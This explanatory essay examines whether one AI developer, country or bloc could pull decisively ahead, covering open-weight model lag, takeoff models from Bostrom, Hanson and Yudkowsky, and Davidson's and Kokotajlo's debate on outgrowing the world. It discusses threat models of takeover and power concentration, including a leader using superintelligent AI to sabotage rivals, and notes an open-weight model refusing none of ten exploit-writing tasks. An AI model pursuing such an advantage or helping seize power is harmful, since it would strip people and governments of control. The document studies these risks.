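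A laboratory can also choose not to share AI that does AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of these agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. A smaller laboratory trying to catch up might be unable to afford that even if it could buy access to the same agents.

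### Whether public tests understate the lag

Most of the estimates start the clock when a model becomes public. If the leader uses a finished model privately for h₁ months before releasing it, and the follower does the same for h₂ months, then

true lag = measured lag + h₁ − h₂

If the measured lag between releases is four months, but the leader waited four months to release its model and the follower waited one, the true lag is seven months. The leader probably waits longer, because followers with open-weight models attract users by being up to date and so have a reason to release quickly. If the leader never releases its best model, the measured lag excludes that model.

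Followers may also train their models to do well on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found a lag of eight months. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and that open-weight developers may be working harder to improve their public scores.

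GLM-5.2, for example, came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public programming test than on a private test of much the same skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Some of this difference could arise without any special training, because easy tests hide differences in ability. A model with ten times another's odds of success might score 99.7% to the other's 97% on an easy test, but 89% to 44% on a hard one. This does not fully explain the results, because the ratio of the odds also grew, from about 1.4 on the public test to about 5 on the private one. The calculation is rough, since PortBench gives marks for partly working programs.

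Developers are also unlikely to train for unusual tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test with questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For someone who wants to use a model to attack computers, the lag may be shorter than any of these figures, because the public version of a closed model may refuse to help. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. But for general ability, the private tests and the unreleased models both suggest that an estimate of three or four months is too low. In 2026 the best open-weight models were probably at least six months behind the best models in existence.

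### Large fixed costs and cheap copies

If copying AI became slow or expensive, a few companies might come to dominate the industry. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that the industry has strong economies of scale, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. A company that sells a quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, while a company that spends as much on training but sells a tenth as many tokens has an average cost of $11 per million. The larger company can charge a price that would put the smaller one out of business.

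In the worst case described in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), advanced AI continues to need large investments and secret knowledge, and a few companies in the United States and China absorb much of the world economy, including energy and transport. They could then cut off a whole country from essential services, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. He considers this outcome unlikely but possible, and notes that it depends on how easy and cheap it is to catch up with the best models.

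So far, developers have caught up cheaply enough to keep pressure on prices. A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model has no training costs to recover. The Manhattan Institute notes that many of these hosts offer the same Chinese models, and that competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as customers were sending through OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

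The lag before competitors catch up determines how long a leader has to earn back its investment. If an equally good open-weight model appears after four months and the price falls to the cost of running it, a leader that spent $1 billion must make $250 million a month above its running costs to break even, compared with $111 million if the lag is nine months. Very fast copying could therefore discourage investment in better models, much as Barro and Sala-i-Martin predicted for countries with weak property rights in ideas.

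Customers have switched developers much more slowly than capabilities have spread. Cloutier and colleagues think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year, yet Anthropic's revenue has stayed high. China's six leading AI companies are about half a year behind in capability, but according to 80,000 Hours, they together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Many customers evidently pay a large premium for the best model or for a supplier they trust.

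Frequent changes of leader are weaker evidence against concentration than they appear, because several rich companies can take turns leading while no others can join them. The leaders can also spend their revenue on more chips, which may put other companies further behind. For now, though, no leader has stayed ahead of the other leaders for long, and the industry is far from a monopoly.

### Having a model and having the chips to run it

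Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it takes hardware. A trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which would fill the memory of four of Nvidia's Rubin chips or seven of Huawei's, and a busy service needs many such sets. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. Extra copies probably add less and less, since they compete for the same data and equipment. If output rose with the square root of the number of copies, the American copies would still produce four times as much as the Chinese ones.

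Some uses of a model require only a few copies. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI calculated a cost of $85 per run for Anthropic's Opus models on attacks of this length, and at that price ten attempts would cost $850. Real targets would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders. But a small state or a criminal group could pay for thousands of attempts, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Open-weight models can therefore give many actors the means to do harm without giving them a larger share of the world economy.

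The shortage of chips also slows work on the next model. Developers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the model they release, and a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers has few left for experiments. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power might keep matching each public model a few months late, but it would struggle to overtake the leader unless it used its chips much more efficiently.

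## Whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world

A developer with more chips can run more copies of its model to do AI research. If those copies improved their successors fast enough, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson has been the argument's most persistent critic.

### Bostrom's takeoff

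Bostrom considers a single AI system built by one project. At first people do nearly all the work of improving it, but it does more of this work itself as it becomes more capable. The *crossover* is when it starts to contribute more than everyone else. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group on his book, the system then becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and later reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a *takeoff*. It is slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

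He models the system's progress with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, O is *optimization power*, the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and R is *recalcitrance*, how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, O rises with I because the system supplies most of the effort. How fast the system's intelligence then grows depends on how R changes.

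Suppose that people supply one unit of effort, the system supplies as many units as its intelligence, and I and R both equal 1 at the crossover, with time in years. The system then takes this long to become 100 times as intelligent:

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to reach I = 100 |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 8 months |
| Stays constant | 3.9 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 95 years |

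A system can pass the crossover and still take a century to become superintelligent. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objects that projects often increase the effort they devote to a technology without taking over the world. The commenter thinks Bostrom's case is too qualitative to show why AI would be different.

Whether a second project could interfere depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the two projects. Bostrom based his expectations about the gap on technologies such as nuclear weapons and rockets, which countries developed years or even decades apart. If the second project is six months behind, a one-week takeoff would end long before the second project began its own, but in a ten-year takeoff the first project would be only a twentieth of the way through by then. Since Bostrom doubts that the takeoff will be slow, he expects a singleton to emerge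 unless the projects collaborate extensively beforehand.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson responded soon after the book came out. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and that economic growth would then become faster and more uneven. But he could not accept a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts out weaker than a single person and within weeks is able to take over the world. The project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together, and everyone else is already trying hard to innovate.

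Better software also helps people outside the project produce better software. A project that does 1% of the world's AI research might find a method that makes researchers ten times as productive. If everyone gets the method, the project still does 1%. If the project keeps it secret, its share rises to about 9%. To match the rest of the world, it would need a secret method that made its researchers about a hundred times as productive. Secrecy also costs it revenue, because it can't sell what it has discovered, while its competitors sell their discoveries to one another and spend the proceeds on more research.

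Bostrom compares the system with a person who has the tools available in a developed country, including all the software on sale. Better tools anywhere should raise the standard the system has to beat, but Bostrom draws this standard as a flat line on his chart. Hanson took this to mean that the project shares nothing and that other people's tools hardly improve during the takeoff.

These objections rest on Hanson's view that intelligence is an average of abilities at many tasks, each of which draws on many separate mental modules. On this view, a system that innovated much better than people across a wide range of subjects would need better versions of thousands of modules, far more than one project could produce. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference.

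He illustrated this by imagining someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who makes an industry at his forge and then uses it to terrify the town into obedience. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people run it in thousands of places.

The comparison fits the development of AI better than it fits control of the result. Huge numbers of researchers, chipmakers and writers contributed to the best AI models, but a finished model is a file that one company can keep to itself. No blacksmith could have owned industry that way. The company would still need other people's chips and electricity to run the model, unless it had something like Yudkowsky's self-contained factory.

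In 2010 Hanson made a similar comparison with cities. One estimate valued the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because people wanted to be near other people. Hardly anyone fears that a company will discover a deep theory of cities, use it to build a vastly better city, and conquer the world with the profits. Hanson says this is because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thinks a good mind does too.

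He made an exception for brain emulation. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the team that solved the last problem might gain a great deal at once. If computers were already far cheaper than human wages by then, the team could become enormously rich.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion. Several of the reasons concern our ancestors. Hanson thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that humans pulled ahead mainly because they could share what they learned. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

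Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence did not become far harder than the last, an AI that could redesign itself might keep improving quickly. If Hanson is right, our ancestors overtook other species because many minds shared their discoveries. That is discouraging for a project that works in secret, although chimpanzees could not take part in the sharing and never caught up.

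### When a lead compounds

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons by splitting atoms. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor at *k* = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had been the same but all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

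For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and the delay is the time before the system can use the further improvement. An AI that had to wait for someone to build a new chip factory would grow slowly even if *k* were above 1. An AI that could rewrite its own software, or rent or steal time on other people's servers, would hardly have to wait.

If knowledge compounds like this, the leading country should be far ahead of all the others by now. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what other countries had already discovered. Large gaps opened where knowledge could not spread. The peoples of the Americas had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than ten thousand years, and by 1492 they had no iron tools,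 guns or ocean-going ships. They were also at a disadvantage because they had few large animals that they could domesticate.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished three ways technological progress might work. If progress is smooth enough, nobody dominates, even if the competitors share nothing. If it is steeper, a leader that shares nothing pulls ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If progress has cliffs, meaning sudden large jumps, or is naturally hard to share, one competitor may make a discovery that lets it take over even though everyone had been sharing until then. It might also start hiding its own results while still reading what the others publish. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second case and AI to the third.

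A small model separates the smooth case from the steep one. Let each competitor's technology A improve at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ

where φ measures how much existing technology helps to produce more. The leader starts 20% ahead, and neither side learns from the other. The table gives the leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's.

| φ | At the start | When the follower has improved 16-fold | When the follower has improved 100-fold |
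|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 60 |

When φ is 0.5, the follower nearly catches up without copying anything. When φ is 1.5, the same small lead becomes overwhelming, and only a steady flow of ideas from leader to follower could prevent it. In the equation, A always rises smoothly, so the equation leaves out the possibility of a single discovery that multiplies the leader's technology before anyone else can learn of it.

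Yudkowsky gives an extreme example, which he does not find plausible himself, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, since using it alone would be worth more than any buyer could offer. So if the returns to self-improvement are high enough, one project wins no matter how open the field was before. Yudkowsky expects a single winner mostly because he believes these returns are high, but this is the premise he has the least direct evidence for.

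### Expecting a winner

Hanson worried that people could bring about a winner-take-all contest by expecting one. His 2008 post *Total Tech Wars* points out that people can treat any important technology as a battle, because every new technology benefits some people more than others. A group that believes its rivals want total victory will refuse to share with them, which gives the rivals a reason to refuse as well. Hanson thought governments were especially prone to this mistake. They have wasted money on many technological races because they overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second.

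In a simple game, two projects each choose whether to share their research or keep it secret. Each gets 10 if both share and 4 if both keep it secret. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the secretive project gets 8. Sharing is the better choice for a project only if it thinks the chance that the other will share is at least two-thirds. If both think the chance is lower, both keep their research secret and get 4 each instead of the 10 they would have preferred.

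Yudkowsky replied that self-fulfilling expectations matter only in the steep case, where sharing decides the outcome. If the secretive project could get 1,000 instead of 8 by taking over the world, as in his example of choosing between trade and conquest, it would do better to stay secretive whatever it expected the other project to do. He also disliked the phrase "total tech war", since one side could win without fighting. Hanson answered that it makes little difference to the losers whether someone shoots them or lets them starve. He accepted that AI might be more winner-take-all than other technologies, but said that anyone claiming this needed an argument that did not depend on what people expected of each other.

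Both could be right about different stages of AI development. While progress is fast but has no sudden jumps, a government that treats AI as a race makes a single winner more likely by restricting what its rivals can buy and learn. If it does this because it wrongly expects a sudden jump, it creates the danger of a single winner that it feared.

### A short lead during fast progress

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could get a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden explosion. He imagined a "soft takeoff" that resembled the Industrial Revolution but went 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate the world since the Industrial Revolution. In a soft takeoff, a lead of four months to three years would contain as much progress as 30 years did before, and technology companies often have leads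 of this length.

He withdrew the main part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If two identical cars accelerate along the same road and one starts three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the lead stays at three seconds. The same is true of two AI projects if each makes all its own progress. But if 90% of a project's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks as the projects speed up, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

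Suppose the field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the field then speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas. If the leader discovers a tenth of the field's 1,000 new ideas each year and keeps them all secret, it needs 27 years to collect the other 2,700. If it discovers 30% of them, it needs nine years.

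Kokotajlo still guessed that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would get a decisive advantage. By this arithmetic, getting it would take longer than the few years he expected the takeoff to last. The company could get it faster if its secret ideas made its own research more productive, so his guess depends on how strong that feedback is.

In the discussion under the review, one commenter suggested that spies and leaks might not speed up along with research, in which case a leader could accumulate secrets faster than rivals could steal them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Another commenter asked why a decisive advantage should depend on the leader's head start in time rather than on how many ideas the leader has that others lack. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be a better model and said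 he would like to see whether the number of years' lead a country needs for dominance has fallen as the world has produced ideas faster.

### How the premises have fared

Hanson's forecasts about AI itself have done worse than his forecasts about competition. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current AI boom resembled earlier ones. By 2026, AI agents were completing research tasks that take a person several hours. He had also expected brain emulation to come first, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the much faster progress of machine learning has made his 2008 position less relevant.

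Modern models also fit badly with Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that engineers improve one at a time. When developers train a larger model on more text, its translation, programming and mathematics usually all improve together. In 2008 Hanson defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades typing common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He expected that if knowledge was as important as Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat believed, other serious AI projects would import what Cyc had collected. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could get knowledge into a computer that way. Language models later acquired knowledge without needing Cyc, by learning to predict text.

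Lenat was right that AI needed an enormous amount of knowledge, though, and Yudkowsky's picture of a single project making a brilliant discovery hasn't matched events much better. The nearest thing to such a discovery was the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models have used since. Hanson told AI Impacts that individual innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer is a good candidate, but it took years of larger models and many smaller inventions to show what it could do. It also gave Google no lasting lead, because OpenAI and others built on the published design.

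Hanson's view that most innovation consists of small steps also rests on older evidence. He noted that the performance of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with no single jump accounting for much of the total gain. In academic research, the few most cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. Both measures could miss a sudden large advance, since a rare discovery can matter enormously without changing the pattern of ordinary ones.

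In 2018, Paul Christiano restated the gradualist case without relying on modules. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is quite good at it, and many competitors will already be using the weaker one. Even so, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

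Yudkowsky listed the conditions that would favour a local or a global explosion, and several can be compared with the industry in 2026:

| Condition | Favours one project | Favours many | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them | Similar designs; methods and training data transfer easily |
| Research | Secret | Published or sold | Closed developers hide many methods; DeepSeek and others publish |
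| Number of projects | Few | Very many | A few leaders and a larger group close behind |
| Source of progress | The AI's own improvements | The whole field | Mostly people, with growing help from AI |
| Followers | Fall further behind | Catch up cheaply | Three to eight months behind, with no clear trend |

Most of this favours Hanson, but the small number of leading projects does not. He compared one project with the whole world, and Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year is still less than a tenth of 1% of world output. But a takeoff depends on the project's share of the research that improves AI. If five companies did most of that research, each would do nearly a fifth, and a secret method that made one of them five times as productive would let it outpace the other four combined.

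Even a global intelligence explosion might leave most people behind. In Yudkowsky's version, AIs trade improvements with one another, but humans can't install those improvements in their own brains. He compares them to the population of a poor country that keeps out foreign investment.

### AI that does AI research

Developers now measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the share itself is uncertain, though the increase is large. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

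These findings are consistent with each other. If AI speeds up a fraction a of the work by a factor s, and the steps have to follow one another, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI did 26% of the work, measured by the time it takes, even infinitely fast AI would speed up research by only 35%. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work. If it did 90% and worked 100 times as fast as people, research would go about nine times as fast. The index does not measure time in this way, so these numbers illustrate the relationship and do not forecast Anthropic's progress.

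Some of the remaining time is spent on experiments, which need chips. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, AI that does everything else instantly can at most double their speed. AI might also choose better experiments or find ways to use smaller ones, which would help more than faster programming. This limit favours developers with many chips over clever newcomers, so it slows a takeoff without making the industry more equal.

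How much a leader can gain by keeping a model to itself depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it makes research 35% faster, four months of private use produce about six weeks of extra progress, which competitors can recover by copying published work or using the model once it is on sale. If it makes research ten times faster, the same four months would produce three years of extra progress at the old pace. Hanson's point that feedback works outside a project as well as inside it holds only when outsiders have similar tools, and a leader with a tenfold advantage would have good reason not to sell the model.

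So far the evidence fits a gradual takeoff with several competitors. It is a weaker guide to later stages, because AI's share of the work rose quickly during 2026 and because the speed-up grows much faster as that share approaches 100%. An increase from 20% to 30% raises the maximum speed-up from 1.25 times to 1.4 times, while an increase from 89% to 99% raises it from 9 times to 100 times. If the lag between developers lengthened as their research became more automated, that would suggest the feedback had begun to favour the leader.

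A company that did pull ahead might not stay independent for long. In 2008 the researcher Carl Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalize it. Christiano thinks it implausible that a single company would gain a decisive advantage, but he told Kokotajlo that a major world power could well get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily. He added that this would take less time if economic and technological progress accelerated.

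## Whether one country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world

Unlike a company, a major power has an army, a tax base and the authority to stop exports. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could produce nearly all of the world's output by growing faster than the others, without attacking anyone. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. He tentatively concludes that the leader, probably the United States or China, could do it, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

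### A lead that grows by itself

Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose that k is 0.05 and that two countries start with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 and do not trade or share technology. After 30 years their outputs are 6 and 1. After 33 years they are about 60 and 1.2, and four months later the equation gives the larger country an infinite output. No real economy could grow that large, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.

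The smaller country follows the same curve as the larger one, 16 years and 8 months behind. That lag never changes, but as growth accelerates, economies grow more in that time. Davidson gives the example of a leader that produces 50% more than its rival while growing by 3% a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. The leader therefore can't dominate until growth becomes very fast. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology an economy could double in weeks.

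The larger country wins in this example because k is the same for both. If the smaller country's k were more than one and a half times as high, it would grow faster from the start and overtake the larger one. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), worry that authoritarian countries could have this kind of advantage, because they may be able to reinvest more of their output or may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

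### The threshold of half

When countries trade freely and share all their technology, each country's growth depends on their combined output. In the example, both would start at 5% a year and would always grow at the same rate as each other, so their shares of the total would stay at 60% and 40% however fast growth became.

A country that left such an arrangement would do badly unless it was very large. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it went alone while everyone else traded, then with the same k its growth would start at 1.25% a year and the others' at 3.75%. After 24 years the others would have ten times their original output, and the American share of world output would have fallen below 5%. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

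A country above the threshold can also demand favorable terms, since it would outgrow the rest of the world even without a deal, and it can refuse any trade that threatens its lead. A country with a quarter of world output has no such alternative, so Davidson doubts that it could reach a majority of world output through trade. He notes that the United States has not done so in a century.

AI might raise the leading country's share of world output above half. If it multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, roughly as happened to Britain between 1500 and 1900, the United States would have 73%. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, because Britain's share rose only from 1% to 8%, and a small country can multiply its share without reducing other countries' shares much.

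An alliance might already be large enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson counts the United States at 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. The total is 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if it lost only Australia. These figures also use market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the same allies' share is less than 40%.

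### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Members of a bloc would have reason to fear one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The winners could keep splitting in this way until only two were left. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc form in the first place.

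However, foresight would not protect everyone. Suppose people know who would be shut out at each stage, and nobody joins a group that would later exclude them. Two people are safe from each other, since neither has a majority. Among three, any two can exclude the third. Among four, it takes three to exclude one, but one of those three would be excluded next and refuses to join, so the four stay together. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. Out of 100 people, 64 could therefore shut out the other 36 without fearing that they would be excluded later.

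Davidson gives four reasons why the precedent might not deter a bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no faction could use against the rest. AI might let them make promises they could not break. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop any part from breaking away. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing. A reader of the essay doubted that a government would be enough, since a few people who owned most of the AI might no longer depend on the rest of the population.

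### Breaking with suppliers

A country with more than half of world output would still need foreign goods, most obviously the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would then stay the same, and a fast-growing economy would soon recover the lost output.

By his own equation, an economy that has shrunk also grows more slowly, so recovery would take longer than it would at the old growth rate. An economy that doubled every year before the break would need almost three years to regain its old output, compared with 19 months at its old growth rate. One that doubled every week would need only about three weeks.

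The losses might also be unequal. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its previous output and the rest fell to half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount. Large economies usually lose less than small ones when trade stops, but a leader in AI could be an exception if its rivals made its chips.

Davidson therefore thinks gradual decoupling is more likely than a sudden break. The leader would keep importing while it built up its own version of each critical industry, so its output would keep growing, though more slowly than it could have. He thinks dominance could seem worth a few weeks or months of slower growth. Other countries could see what the leader was doing and would have the same period to replace what they bought from it.

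### Technology that the leader cannot keep

Davidson considers the strongest objection to be that followers can copy what the leader has to discover. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect a country to keep every chip, phone and robot out of foreign hands.

The leading country's own companies would also reduce its lead. A company that sells a new robot abroad makes a profit, but the sale helps foreign engineers learn to build robots, and everyone at home shares the loss. To prevent this, the government would have to ban sales that made the country richer. In principle, it could instead charge foreigners enough to make up for the lost lead. But all the sellers would have to act together, and so would all the buyers, since any country could wait for another to pay and then learn from that country.

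Davidson adds that most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. If American AI systems could direct workers in Germany to build advanced robots in existing German factories, many American companies would want the business. If they competed for it, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots and the German government could tax them. An American company with a monopoly could keep much more of the gain and might use it to buy the factories.

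A country as divided as the United States would struggle to maintain the necessary discipline. Many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies. Davidson sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the export controls they already place on AI chips. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop a country or bloc from reaching 90% of world output.

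Davidson compares full sharing with none, but real countries would fall somewhere in between. The following illustration is not from his essay. Let each side grow from its own output plus a fraction s of the other's:

dYᵢ/dt = kYᵢ(Yᵢ + sYⱼ)

If s is 0, neither side gains anything from the other, and if s is 1 they share everything. Suppose they start at 60% and 40%.

| Fraction shared (s) | Leader's share after it grows 100-fold | Leader's share after it grows a million-fold |
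|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Partly open borders slow the leader's rise over the rest of the world but don't prevent it. If growth continues for long enough, a follower that gets half the benefit of the leader's progress ends up almost as far behind as one that gets none. A follower needs nearly all of that benefit to keep its relative position. The gap also depends on how much growth is still to come. If the follower gets half the benefit (s = 0.5), the leader has about four times the follower's output after growing 100-fold, and nearly 300 times after growing a million-fold.

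The equation leaves out any advantage the follower gains from being behind. A country with many technologies left to copy can grow faster than the leader, as Japan did after 1945 and China did after 1980. If that advantage grew with the gap, the follower's share would eventually stop falling, even with s well below 1. The table is therefore closer to a worst case for followers who can still copy what they see.

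### A six-month lead

Replying to the essay, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as it does today, foreign engineers would still need months to examine a new product and build a factory for their own version. In six months, the leader would make 50 years of progress at today's rate, so the copy would be obsolete before anyone could use it. He also expected leaks to stop, since a spy can't recruit an employee at a company where AI does all the research.

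Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well. An engineer who has a finished product to study starts with more clues than its inventor had, so there is no obvious reason for invention to speed up more than copying. He also thought that spying accounted for only a small part of diffusion, and that companies reveal more through what they sell and publish.

Davidson assumed that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed that they would not. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, AI eventually makes the leading project's algorithms improve 100 times as fast. At that point, a project six months behind would not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that with progress this fast, a six-month lead might be as big an advantage as having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer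 and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germany might then fail to keep up even if it used Chinese AI.

They still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expects software progress to slow eventually, and followers to then get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had years of rapid growth ahead, the followers could catch up in those years. Kokotajlo expects the growth in software to overlap with the growth in robots and factories. He thinks by the time followers had comparable AI, the leader would own more than half of the equipment that mattered for further growth and could cut them off. He suggested even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he withdrew a version of the example in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the United States would catch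 up too quickly.

A leader might also extend its lead by sabotaging its rivals. Kokotajlo reasons that a group with the only superintelligent AI would know its rivals were a few months behind, and would ask the AI for ways to delay them. A company might do this without violence by persuading its government to combine every developer's chips in one national project, which would then run that company's models.

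Davidson considers sabotage Kokotajlo's best argument, because it would weaken the bargaining position of the leader's suppliers. If the leader offered the chip-tool maker ASML a poor deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. It would lose that option if sabotage kept the runner-up from ever catching up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could also hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers and employees to change sides. Davidson replies that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that replacing the company would take many months.

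Kokotajlo also doubts that followers could copy what a superintelligence designed. People might not understand how some of its products worked, or might understand them but be unable to make them. This is plausible for followers who have only human engineers. A follower with slightly older AI might understand much more, and it could run a copied AI model on its own chips without understanding the model. So far, followers have repeatedly matched the best AI models within months, though people designed most of what they had to copy.

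### One company against the world

A company that pulled ahead could keep secrets more easily than a country could, because it would not have to stop thousands of other firms from selling. Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, while lobbying the government to leave it alone.

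The company would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so the company would have to own machines that built more machines. In his example, it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before its competitors catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion.

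Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

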